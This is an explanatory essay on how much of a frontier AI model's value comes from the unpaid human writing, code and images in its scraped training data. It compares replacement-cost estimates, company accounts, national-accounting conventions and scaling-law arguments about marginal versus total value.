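# Who created a frontier AI model's value? Accounting for the human work in web-scraped training data

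## What goes into a frontier model, and what "creating its value" can mean

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It is a very large computer program that writes text and code, answers questions and often handles images. Examples include Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, images and code, most of which people made for some other purpose and without payment from the developer. Leading developers now take in billions of dollars a quarter. Economists, computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have given very different answers about how much of the models' value comes from the people who made that material. Some of the difference is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "value" and "created".

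### How developers make a model

The work starts with a crawler, a program that opens a web page, saves a copy, follows the links and repeats the process on each linked page. The copies are scraped data, meaning material that a developer takes automatically from websites, usually without asking or paying anyone. Developers can run their own crawlers or start from free public collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and LAION, a list of web images with their captions. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) classes both as an open commons and estimates that crawlers can't ordinarily reach roughly 99% of the world's data, which is in private databases, behind login walls or in specialist collections.

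Most of a raw crawl is junk, so developers extract the text from each page, discard menus and advertisements, delete duplicates and drop spam. They often do part of the sorting with a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text that people already consider good. Software then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

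The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. If the model gave that token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half and 2.30 for one tenth. The average penalty over many tokens is called the loss. Over trillions of tokens, the model gets better at spelling and grammar, then at facts and how arguments and programs work, because all of these help it predict the next token. People typed nearly all of the tokens it learns to predict.

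Developers train a good text predictor further to make it a useful assistant. Contractors write sample conversations and rank the model's replies, and specialists write hard problems with worked solutions. This stage therefore depends much more than the earlier training does on material that developers commission and pay for. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to high scores.

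Developing a frontier model takes a lot of trial and error. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went on the final runs that produced released models. It puts the share at about 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending went on experiments, unreleased models, and synthetic data, meaning text that one model generates to train another.

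Synthetic data and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, both make the human work harder to trace. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A model that learns this way still draws on human writing, but indirectly, and a search of its training set would not find the original writers.

### The human work in the data, and the other inputs

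Embedded labour is the human work that went into making the training material. It includes writing news reports, novels, encyclopaedia articles, product reviews and blog posts. It also includes answering questions on forums, publishing working code and discussing its faults, taking photographs, drawing, and writing captions. LAION's image collections rely on one kind of caption, the short descriptions that website authors attach to pictures for readers who cannot see them.

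Editors and moderators are easier to forget. An editor who cuts a muddled paragraph from an encyclopaedia article improves the text by making it shorter, and a moderator who deletes spam improves a forum without adding any tokens. Voting can also count as work on the data. When OpenAI assembled the training text for GPT-2, its 2019 model, it took web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit users in effect did the first round of quality control. Any method that credits people by the number of tokens they contributed will miss most of this work.

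"Unpaid" also mostly means that the *developer* did not pay people for using their work. A newspaper reporter earned a salary for the article, and the newspaper earned money from readers and advertisers. A programmer may have published code to get a better job, while many forum users wanted to help. Whether these people had already received enough from someone else is a separate question.

Besides scraped data, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, the electricity to power and cool them, and research staff who decide what to try. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

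Developers also use published science, which they mostly get for free. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a paper that Google researchers published in 2017. Denain and Wu list publications among the ways lagging companies learn what works without repeating the leaders' experiments. A research paper can be an input in two ways, since engineers read it for its methods and the model trains on its text.

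### Scraped data in the developers' accounts

One way to start estimating what each input contributes is to look at what it costs. The best-known cost breakdown, now more than two years old, is *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which covers the development of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The total includes wear on hardware during both experiments and final training, and research staff's pay, including company shares. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

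These three categories add up to 100%, but the study's cost model had no category for data. The percentages show only how developers divided their spending among chips, people and power, so they are not evidence that data cost nothing.

A newer breakdown from Epoch AI covers three companies' total spending, including the cost of serving customers. The percentages below are calculated from its dollar figures.

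| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing for research and training | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, together with "other" | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included under staff | 27% | 15% |

The Anthropic column is the least reliable because it is based on press reports of the company's projections. The other two columns come from documents that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Data has no separate line here either, so any payments for it must be included in another category, probably "other".

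Two reports on larger and more recent accounts give no figure for data. OpenAI's costs for 2025 came to about $34 billion, of which research and development took roughly $19 billion and sales and marketing just under $6 billion, according to Financial Times figures relayed in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, about 53% of its operating costs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which cites the company's stock-market filing.

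Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a partial exception. Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post on Z.ai's prospectus, puts data annotation at 6–7% of research and development costs and computing at about 70%. If those shares held in the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent roughly $15–18 million on annotation in those six months. But annotation is work the company ordered and paid for, such as labelling examples, so the figure doesn't account for the forum posts and articles in the training data. Dolphin Research, an investment research firm, found that the Zhipu and MiniMax filings "reveal little" about data, and suggested this is because data use raises compliance and privacy issues.

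Anthropic's filing mentions the scraped material elsewhere, among the risks to investors. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, from the AI copyright newsletter ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), quotes the company's position that courts have not yet authoritatively settled how copyright law applies to modern model training. It is odd that a main ingredient of the model appears in the filing as a possible future cost.

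The gap exists because accounts record what a company pays, and developers pay almost nothing for most of what they scrape. The price of an input doesn't show how much it contributes. A fishing company's books list boats, fuel and crew but not the fish in the sea, and that omission doesn't mean that the fish contribute nothing to the catch, or that they contribute most of it. Researchers have tried to fill the gap by estimating what it would cost to have people write such a dataset from scratch, a sum that no developer has had to pay. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas make a related complaint about economics, where the standard models of production have no separate term for data and fold it into capital, labour or technology.

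### Four things that "value" can mean

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show how much a model's measured value depends on the choice of measure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging customers for the tokens its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Revenue is a generous measure of value because it doesn't subtract what the company spent to earn it.

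Profit does take account of that, but the word can refer to three different figures, and only one of them was positive for Anthropic in the same quarter. Operating expenses of $17.5 billion left an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Nolan notes that without the donation charges and the staff's pay in shares, the business made an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which works out at a profit of about $2.5 billion. The net loss was $23.3 billion.

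The company's market value is what investors would pay for all of it, which depends on the profits they expect over many years. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic could list its shares at a valuation above $1 trillion, but the price range in the filing was still blank on 2 November, according to Rijo. A rise in market value can also reduce reported profit. Most of that $23.3 billion net loss came from an accounting charge for the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares and tend to gain value when the shares do.

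Benefit to users is the hardest of the four to observe. Economists usually define it as the most a person would have paid for something, minus what they did pay. A programmer who would have paid $200 a month for a tool that costs $20 gains $180 a month, but that gain doesn't appear in any company's accounts. People who use a free version pay no subscription fees and may still benefit a great deal. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Customers kept the part of that money they would otherwise have spent on the same usage.

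Which measure of value is being divided may matter more than whether the share owed to scraped data is 5% or 20%. Suppose the share is a tenth. That would be $1.7 billion of the quarter's revenue, about $250 million of the adjusted profit, or a loss of $57 million if the operating result is used. A tenth of a $1 trillion company is $100 billion, but that figure covers all the years ahead and cannot be added to the quarterly ones.

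### Four questions about the work

"Created" is just as ambiguous. Suppose a retired engineer spends two hours writing a forum answer that explains why a calendar program fails in leap years. A crawler copies the page, and some years later a model trains on it.

The question of how much work went in is about the past, and its natural units are hours or wages. It can be unclear which work to count. Besides the two hours, the total could include a share of the moderator's evening, or of the thirty years over which the engineer learned the subject. But nobody has to look inside a model to answer the question.

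To find out what would be lost without the material, researchers compare a model trained on it with one that was not. They have to decide how much to remove, since removing this one answer, every answer about leap years, and the entire forum are three different experiments. They also have to specify what kind of loss they mean. If every developer lost the same forum, all their models might become worse at programming, which would hurt users, but revenue might hardly change because customers would have no better alternative.

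The page's value can mean what it would sell for, and contracts and prices are the evidence for this. That amount depends on who may sell the page, which could be the forum's owner rather than the engineer, on how many similar pages are for sale, and on whether the buyer believes it needs permission to use the page.

No measurement can settle what its makers are owed without a moral or legal principle. One person may think that effort creates a claim, another that only a useful contribution does. A third may care mainly about whether the engineer agreed to the use, and a fourth may hold that someone who gave an answer away to everyone is owed nothing.

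An answer to any one of these is weak evidence about the others. Someone may spend two hours writing an explanation that a hundred other pages already give, then a minute writing a one-line correction that is the only record of some fault. A material can be indispensable and still cheap, as water is in most cities. A low price shows what the seller could get, but it is a poor guide to what the seller deserved if the buyer could have taken the goods without paying.

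## Counting the work: hours, wages and replacement cost

The usual way to price the work in scraped text is to estimate its replacement cost, which is what it would cost to produce an equivalent dataset from scratch. This requires only the size of the dataset, a working speed and a wage.

### Paying people to write it all again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, priced the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They started from the cost data that Cottier and colleagues had compiled and kept the language models with a known dataset size. For each model they took the cost of the training run, which consists of wear on the chips, electricity and, for a few models, engineers' pay. They then worked out what it would cost to pay people to write the same number of words:

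cost = (words ÷ words written per hour) × hourly wage

The estimate assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the legal minimum wages in 167 countries. Ten trillion words would take about 5.6 billion hours, which is a year's full-time work for some 2.8 million people. They would cost about $21 billion, or about a fifth of a cent per word.

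Both assumptions are deliberately conservative. Thirty words a minute is slow for typing but extremely fast for writing, because it leaves almost no time to think, look anything up or correct mistakes. At these rates, a 70,000-word novel would take 39 hours and cost $150. Kandpal and Raffel's own paper would have taken about two hours, though they note that it took considerably longer.

They also checked the method against the Encyclopaedia Britannica. It gives a cost of $85,560 for the encyclopaedia's 40 million words, but the 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing, or 80 cents a word. That is about 400 times the estimate.

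Even at the low rates, every dataset in the study would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run. Kandpal and Raffel give the general range as 10 to 1,000 times. The figure is 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times, far above that range, for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024.

These ratios are less informative than the dollar figures because they also depend on how much the developer spent on training. If a developer halves its training costs while using the same text, its ratio doubles.

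Kandpal and Raffel conclude that paying the writers should be the most expensive part of making a model. That holds for the training runs they studied, but it is less clear for a frontier developer's whole research effort, of which the final runs are a small part. OpenAI spent roughly $19 billion on research and development in 2025, about what ten trillion words would cost at a wage of $3.85 an hour. It also has to spend on research every year, while a dataset, once written, can be used for several models.

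They also compared the dataset costs with the annual revenue of ten developers. The dataset would have cost more than 10% of a year's revenue for eight of them, and more than a full year's revenue for three. Such comparisons date quickly. A $21 billion dataset equals almost four years of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2025, but less than four months at its rate a year later.

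The dollar figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of $1 to $50 an hour for people who label data for AI developers. The table below applies those rates to ten trillion words. It assumes a writing speed of 500 words an hour, an illustrative figure for text that needs some research and editing.

| Assumption | Cost of 1,000 words | Cost of 10 trillion words |
|---|---|---|
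| 30 words a minute at $1 an hour | $0.56 | $5.6 billion |
| 30 words a minute at $3.85 an hour | $2.14 | $21 billion |
| 30 words a minute at $50 an hour | $28 | $278 billion |
| 500 words an hour at $50 an hour | $100 | $1 trillion |
| Actual cost of Britannica's 15th edition | $800 | $8 trillion |

Neither end of the table describes the web as a whole. An encyclopaedia needs expert contributors and editors, while plenty of people write forum posts about as fast as they can type. So the Britannica check is good evidence that $21 billion is too low for careful reference writing, but weak evidence about the average page.

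### Whose wage to use

Statisticians have long had a similar problem with cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, which take a great deal of work and have no price. Schreyer and Diewert's *Household Production, Leisure, and Living Standards* describes the two usual ways to value an hour of this work. Replacement cost uses the pay of someone hired to do the job. Opportunity cost uses what the person doing it could have earned in the same time. If a lawyer who earns $200 an hour spends an hour cleaning the house, and a cleaner would charge $25, the hour is worth $25 by replacement cost and $200 by opportunity cost.

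The choice also affects estimates for whole countries. Statistics Canada's *Estimating the economic value of unpaid household activities in Canada* values that work in 2019 at C$860 billion by opportunity cost, or 37% of GDP, and at C$582 billion by replacement cost, or 25%. The accompanying table shows that both figures use the same 31.6 billion hours, so the difference comes entirely from the hourly wage, which is about C$27 for opportunity cost and C$18 for replacement cost. The table also uses the same hours for every year from 2015 to 2019, so the C$65 billion rise in replacement-cost value over that period came entirely from higher wages.

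The retired engineer spent two hours on a forum answer about leap years. If the answer is 300 words long, Kandpal and Raffel's method values it at 64 cents, because the method allows ten minutes for typing. Two hours at the same wage come to $7.70, and hiring a programmer for two hours at $60 an hour would cost $120. The opportunity cost could be higher than that if the engineer turned down consulting work to write the answer, or close to nothing if the engineer would otherwise have watched television.

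The Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts' *Unpaid Household Service Work* (2020), a draft for the statisticians who set the rules for measuring economies, recommends valuing unpaid household work at replacement cost, using specialist rates. It allows some discretion where a fully qualified tradesperson's rate would be too high. Applying this to training text would mean using a programmer's pay for code and a doctor's pay for medical explanations instead of one low wage for everything, which would raise the estimate many times over.

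Opportunity cost better measures what the writers gave up, while replacement cost is closer to what a developer would have had to pay. The two can differ greatly. For example, someone who enjoyed writing a film review may have given up very little, but a developer would still have had to pay a replacement reviewer.

### How national accounts treat data

The System of National Accounts is the set of international rules for calculating GDP, and its 2025 edition treats data as an asset that companies produce, much like software. Most companies collect data for their own use and never sell it, so it has no market price and statisticians value it at what the company spent to collect it. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft of the relevant chapter, lists the costs of planning the collection, accessing the information and recording it. Payments to the people whose information the company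 collects would also count, if it made any.

Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, describes how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis plans to calculate the value of data. For each occupation, the bureau would multiply the number of employees by their average wage and by the share of their time spent producing data. It would then scale up the total to cover equipment and other inputs. Suppose a developer employs 200 people at $200,000 a year, and they spend 30% of their time gathering and cleaning training text. That time costs $12 million in wages, so with a scaling factor of 1.6 the bureau would record the dataset at about $19 million.

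If that dataset held ten trillion words, Kandpal and Raffel's method would value it at over a thousand times as much. Both calculations are valid, but theirs measures the work of writing the words rather than the work of collecting them.

The accounts do include paid writing elsewhere, for instance in a newspaper's costs, but they mostly omit unpaid writing. The UN draft assumes that people who post online without pay do it for leisure, and it leaves out the work of volunteers who maintain public wikis. It describes what platforms gain from such content as a positive externality, meaning a benefit someone receives without paying for it.

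This is a convention about what GDP covers, not a finding that the work is worthless. The 2020 guidance on household work counts an activity as productive if one could hire someone else to do it, as one could for writing an encyclopaedia article. *Time-use and economic activity* (2025) notes that the new rules also recommend supplementary accounts, in which statisticians price unpaid activities by their market equivalents. The UN draft allows an account of this kind for content that users post on free platforms.

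The Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* recommends keeping the cost of an AI training dataset separate from the value of the AI software, partly because the dataset could also help to produce other things. The exception is a dataset that a developer assembles for a single AI program and cannot reuse.

### Code and images

Words per minute is a particularly poor measure of the work in code. Programmers spend much of their time on design, testing and finding faults, and a good programmer can improve a program by deleting much of it. Cost estimators therefore use models fitted to past software projects. One such model, COCOMO II, estimates effort from the number of lines, with adjustments for factors such as the team's experience. With its standard settings, a 10,000-line program takes about 37 person-months, or 5,600 hours. At eight words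 to a line, typing the same program at the speed Kandpal and Raffel assume would take 44 hours.

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou used COCOMO II in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a study of the free programs that companies build their own software on. Willison (2025) quotes their two main figures, a "supply-side" value of $4.15 billion and a "demand-side" value of $8.8 trillion. The supply-side value is the cost of rewriting the widely used programs once, as The Decoder explains, and the demand-side value is what it would cost if every company that uses them had to write them itself.

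Both figures cover the same programs. They differ by a factor of about 2,100 because software is nonrival, meaning that many people can use it at once without using it up, and the larger figure is calculated as if thousands of companies each repeated the same work.

The $8.8 trillion figure is also not what companies would be willing to pay. Open Path's *questioning the value of open source software* lays out the argument that companies would need about 3.5 times their current budget to cover the rebuilding cost on top of the $3.4 trillion they already spent on software. But companies that faced such a bill would share the work, buy from a supplier that had written the program once, or do without the software.

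Training text has the same ambiguity. If ten developers all want the same ten trillion words, writing them once costs $21 billion, or about $2 billion per developer, but writing them separately for each one costs $214 billion.

Images have no equivalent of a word count. A phone snapshot takes a few seconds, while a detailed drawing may take ten hours. At $3.85 an hour, a billion snapshots at five seconds each come to about $5 million, and a billion such drawings come to $38.5 billion, so any total for a large image collection depends mostly on a guess about the mix of image types. Counting caption words doesn't solve this, because a ten-word caption costs two cents at Kandpal and Raffel's rates whatever the picture shows. An hourly wage also leaves out what photographers pay for travel, equipment and models.

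National accounts also classify pictures differently. The task team's handbook excludes most photos and videos from its definition of data, and some count as artistic works instead. According to a footnote, AI training may change how statisticians classify them.

### Costs that someone has already met

Kandpal and Raffel present their figure as an estimate of the compensation owed to the people who wrote the text. But these people mostly wrote for other readers, and many were paid for it. Suppose a newspaper paid a reporter $500 for an article in 2015. The newspaper either recovered that money from its readers and advertisers or failed to, long before any model trained on the article. The $500 is a sunk cost. The copying may still hurt the newspaper, for instance if readers start asking a chatbot for the news, but the $500 doesn't measure that loss.

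This objection is weaker for the retired engineer, whom nobody paid. Replacement cost doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the length of the text. To work out what is still owed, someone would have to subtract what each writer had already received, perhaps including a better job or a reputation, and nobody has those figures. Kandpal and Raffel come closest to the problem when they consider the comparison with a human learner, who doesn't usually pay the full cost of creating public material.

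The same article can also serve any number of readers and models. If 50 models train on it and each developer owes $500, the total is $25,000 for $500 worth of work. If the developers split the cost, each owes $10, or less once the newspaper's readers have covered their part. Accountants call this a joint cost. They can divide it by number of users, by revenue or in some other way, but the cost alone doesn't determine which method to use. Adding up Kandpal and Raffel's totals for different models would also count some work more than once, because developers often train on the same pages.

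The word count also includes text that took little or no new human work. Developers delete many duplicates, but some near-copies survive, along with cookie notices and product listings generated by software. If 300 sites reprint a news-agency story with small changes and every version stays in the dataset, the method counts the work of writing it 300 times. Machine-written pages cost almost nothing to produce, but the method values them at the full rate. If a fifth of a ten-trillion-word dataset were text of these kinds, excluding it would lower the estimate from $21 billion to $17 billion. That correction is small compared with the uncertainty about wages and writing speed, and including the missing work of editors and moderators would raise the estimate.

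A deeper problem is that effort does not necessarily produce value. Kandpal and Raffel define replacement cost as the cost of an *equally useful* dataset, but they calculate the cost of an equally *long* one. Ten trillion words about people's breakfasts would also cost $21 billion, but a model trained on them would be very poor. Cases like this are a problem for the labour theory of value, which holds that the work that goes into a thing determines its worth, and most economists have abandoned the theory.

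Cost can also understate value. A one-line correction takes little work to write, but it is valuable if it is the only record of a fault. *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* criticises cost-based methods and argues that national accounts understate what data is worth.

### What developers were spared

One reply to these objections is that cost still measures what developers saved by getting the text they needed without paying anyone to write it. That saving is the same whether or not the writers had already earned something from the text.

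This is right in principle, but the saving is often smaller than the replacement cost. A traveller who crosses a free bridge saves at most the ferry fare, however much the bridge cost to build. In the same way, a developer saves only what its cheapest alternative would have cost. If every alternative costs more than the text is worth to the developer, it would do without, so the saving cannot exceed that worth either:

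saving = the smallest of (cost of writing the text again, cost of the cheapest adequate substitute, what the text is worth to the developer)

The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* recommends a similar comparison with the next-best alternative for users of free software.

Suppose rewriting the text would cost $21 billion, a licence for adequate existing text would cost $3 billion, and the model would earn $10 billion before any payment for text. Free scraping then saves the developer $3 billion. If the only alternative is rewriting the text, the developer would abandon the model, so scraping is worth $10 billion to it. Scraping saves the full $21 billion only if the model would earn at least that much and no substitute costs less.

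Developers could instead license existing text, at prices that depend heavily on bargaining, or use public-domain and freely licensed collections, which Kandpal and Raffel put at hundreds of billions to trillions of words each. They could also use less text, since they collect so much partly because it is nearly free. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which training on the same text four times did little harm to the model. If that carried over to ten trillion words, a developer could pay for a quarter of the text and train on it four times, which would cut the bill from $21 billion to about $5 billion.

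Machine-written text is another substitute, at least for some purposes. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) prices preference data, the comparisons between two replies that developers use in the later stages of training, at about $1.30 for each human comparison and one to two cents for each model-generated one. The $1.30 is explicitly an estimate of what it would cost to commission such data now, not what the original datasets cost, and one of those datasets came from existing Reddit posts. These prices don't carry over directly to pretraining. The models that generate the cheaper comparisons also learned from human writing, so part of the saving comes from the same unpaid work.

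Replacement cost is closest to an actual expense where there is little existing text to copy, as in communities with little text in their own language. These communities would have to pay people to write new text or fall back on synthetic text. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), which is about such communities, relies on Kandpal and Raffel's estimate and concludes that, even at the low end, collecting enough new text would be out of reach for many of them.

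A developer of English-language models had cheaper options than hiring 2.8 million typists. If it lost access to a set of web pages, it could license text or use old books or another model's output. But those options depend on other people's text remaining available. If all existing writing became unavailable to every developer at once, most of these substitutes would disappear too, and the cost of writing it again would be much closer to the cost that developers actually avoided.

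## Why one more text adds little when all the text together is essential

The contrast between losing a few web pages and losing all existing writing resembles an old puzzle in economics about water and diamonds. People need water to survive, yet they pay far more for diamonds, which they can live without. In the 1870s economists resolved this by distinguishing a good's total value from its marginal value, which is what one more unit adds.

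Suppose a household uses 500 litres of water a day. It would pay $50 for the ten litres it drinks and cooks with, but only a tenth of a cent for the last litre, which goes on the lawn. If any one litre goes missing, the lawn gets less, so every litre has a marginal value of a tenth of a cent. All 500 marginal values add up to 50 cents, although the household would pay more than $50 to keep its whole supply. Diamonds have a high marginal value because they are so scarce that even the last one sold goes to someone willing to pay a lot for it.

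Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the marginal argument about training data, saying that what most creators make individually "isn't valuable enough for it to matter" (quoted in *Is Zuckerberg right to say that your specific creative work has no value...*). *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) also treats it as well established that a single work in a massive training set often has a marginal value close to zero. Both may be right about each work separately, just as the household can spare any one litre, but it doesn't follow that the works are worth little together.

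### Marginal value in a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

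Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict the next word a person will write. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

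Only the last term depends on the amount of text. Differentiating it gives the marginal value of a token, meaning the fall in loss from adding one more:

−dL/dD = βB/D^(β+1)

Each additional token therefore adds less as the dataset grows. With β = 0.28, doubling the dataset cuts a token's marginal value by 59%.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The model and constants are now of historical interest, so the example below only illustrates how such a law behaves.

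The data term, B/D^β, is about 0.163. Multiplying it by β and dividing by 1.4 trillion gives the marginal value of one token, so a book of 100,000 tokens lowers the loss by about 3 billionths. If the developer loses 99% of the text, the data term grows by a factor of 100^0.28, or 3.63, and the loss rises by 0.43. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the actual next token then falls from about 14% to about 9%.

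The full dataset is as long as 14 million such books. Their marginal values add up to only 0.046, about a tenth of the damage from removing 99% of them. The sum is small because each marginal value is the harm from removing one book while all the others remain. After 13 million books are removed, removing the next one does about 29 times as much harm as removing the first. Paying every author the marginal value of their book would therefore leave most of the value unassigned, a problem the Shapley value is meant to solve.

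*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants in the 2022 formula, using about 240 of the original results reconstructed from a chart. It found that the published formula fitted those results badly. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. With the new constants, the data term falls by more than half, to 0.075, but one more text still adds little and all the text together is still essential.

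| Text removed | Rise in loss, 2022 constants | Rise in loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| One book of 100,000 tokens | 0.000000003 | 0.000000002 |
| Half of all text | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| 90% of all text | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 99% of all text | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Marginal values of all 14 million books, added up | 0.046 | 0.028 |

The figures for losing 99% of the text are the least reliable, and probably too low. That cut leaves 0.2 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude five runs with fewer than 0.4 because their losses were far higher than the formula could account for. In the formula, losing a given amount of text harms small and large models equally, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that it harmed larger models more. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's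 predictions get worse the further they go beyond the training runs used to fit it.

The formula breaks down at zero tokens, where it gives an infinite loss. An untrained model that spread its guesses evenly over 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, against 1.94 for the model trained on all the text. By this measure, the first 1% of the text accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Almost any 1% would do, so no particular group of writers can claim credit for that improvement. Loss is also a poor guide to what a model earns, since customers may pay nothing for a model that learned only the easy part.

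### When one text can replace another

The scaling law treats every token as equally useful, so it doesn't help identify which texts' removal would make a model worse. The effect of removing a text depends largely on whether other texts could replace it, as other pages on leap years might replace the retired engineer's forum answer.

The other pages needn't use the same words, or even the same language. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, calculated how training on each of 1,000 web texts would adjust a model's parameters, then did the same for their Chinese, French and German translations. In small models, the adjustments mostly reflected language and wording, but in more capable models, a text and its translation pushed the parameters in similar directions. A French page about leap years may therefore make the engineer's answer redundant, but only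 for a model capable enough to connect the two.

Close matches also become more common as collections grow. Kazdan and colleagues compared about 190 million educational web pages from which software had already removed duplicates. Beyond roughly ten million pages, close matches increased much faster than the trend in smaller samples implied. In a wholly synthetic collection, this happened at about a tenth of that size.

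If similar items can replace one another, it makes sense to measure a dataset by the range of material it covers instead of the number of items it has. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained models on subsets with equal numbers of pictures from each category. Models trained on small, well-chosen subsets performed better than models trained on large, poor ones at every training budget they tried.

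The score that best predicted the results is called facility location. For every picture in the full collection, it finds the most similar picture in the subset, then adds up the similarities. A near-copy of a picture already in the subset adds almost nothing, while the first picture of an unusual dog breed can add a lot. The Vendi Score, another measure of diversity, stopped predicting results well when the researchers maximized it, so variety alone isn't enough. Random subsets of the same size performed similarly. This fits the idea that one random sample of the web is about as good as another, although the experiments used pictures, not text.

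Bilmes and colleagues also prove that common scaling laws are submodular, meaning that an item never adds more to a large collection than to a smaller part of it. The items' marginal values therefore can't add up to more than the total value.

That guarantee fails when texts make one another more useful. If an obscure programming language survives only in one program and one manual, each nearly useless without the other, removing either destroys nearly all the value, so the two marginal values add up to almost twice the total. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found milder effects of this kind in 52 existing models, most clearly between code and mathematics. On one programming test, removing code from the training mixture cut β from 0.45 to 0.18, so ten times as much text would shrink the data term by 34% instead of 65%. Most of the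 evidence comes from correlations between models, but when the researchers trained new models on the mixtures they expected to be best and worst, the results came out in the predicted order.

### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on the old text again. Two groups have recently measured how well this works using a number called η (eta), the worth of a repeated token relative to a fresh one. In the version of the scaling law that Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) propose in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, the data term becomes

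B/(D + ηD′)^β

where D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens. If η is 1 they are as good as new text, and if it is 0 they are useless.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass over the training data is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average worth of repeated tokens falls to half that of new ones after about four or five passes for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models with 300.

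Even a very large group of texts can then have a small marginal value. If Chinchilla's developers had had only half their text and trained on it once, the model's loss would have been 0.035 higher, according to the 2022 formula. Training on that half twice, with η at 0.87, would have cut the increase to 0.003. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that repetition helps less. Extrapolating their fit to a model of Chinchilla's size gives an η of roughly 0.56 and an increase of 0.012, which is still only about a third of the increase without repetition.

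The two groups also disagree about the trend as tokens per parameter increase. Repeated text keeps more of its value in Chai and Xiong's results and less in Qin and colleagues'. Chai and Xiong directly compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text, while Qin and colleagues inferred η from a fitted curve, where a tiny error in the loss can become a large error in η. That is a reason to trust Chai and Xiong more on this point. But all these models had at most two billion parameters, so the figures for frontier models are guesses.

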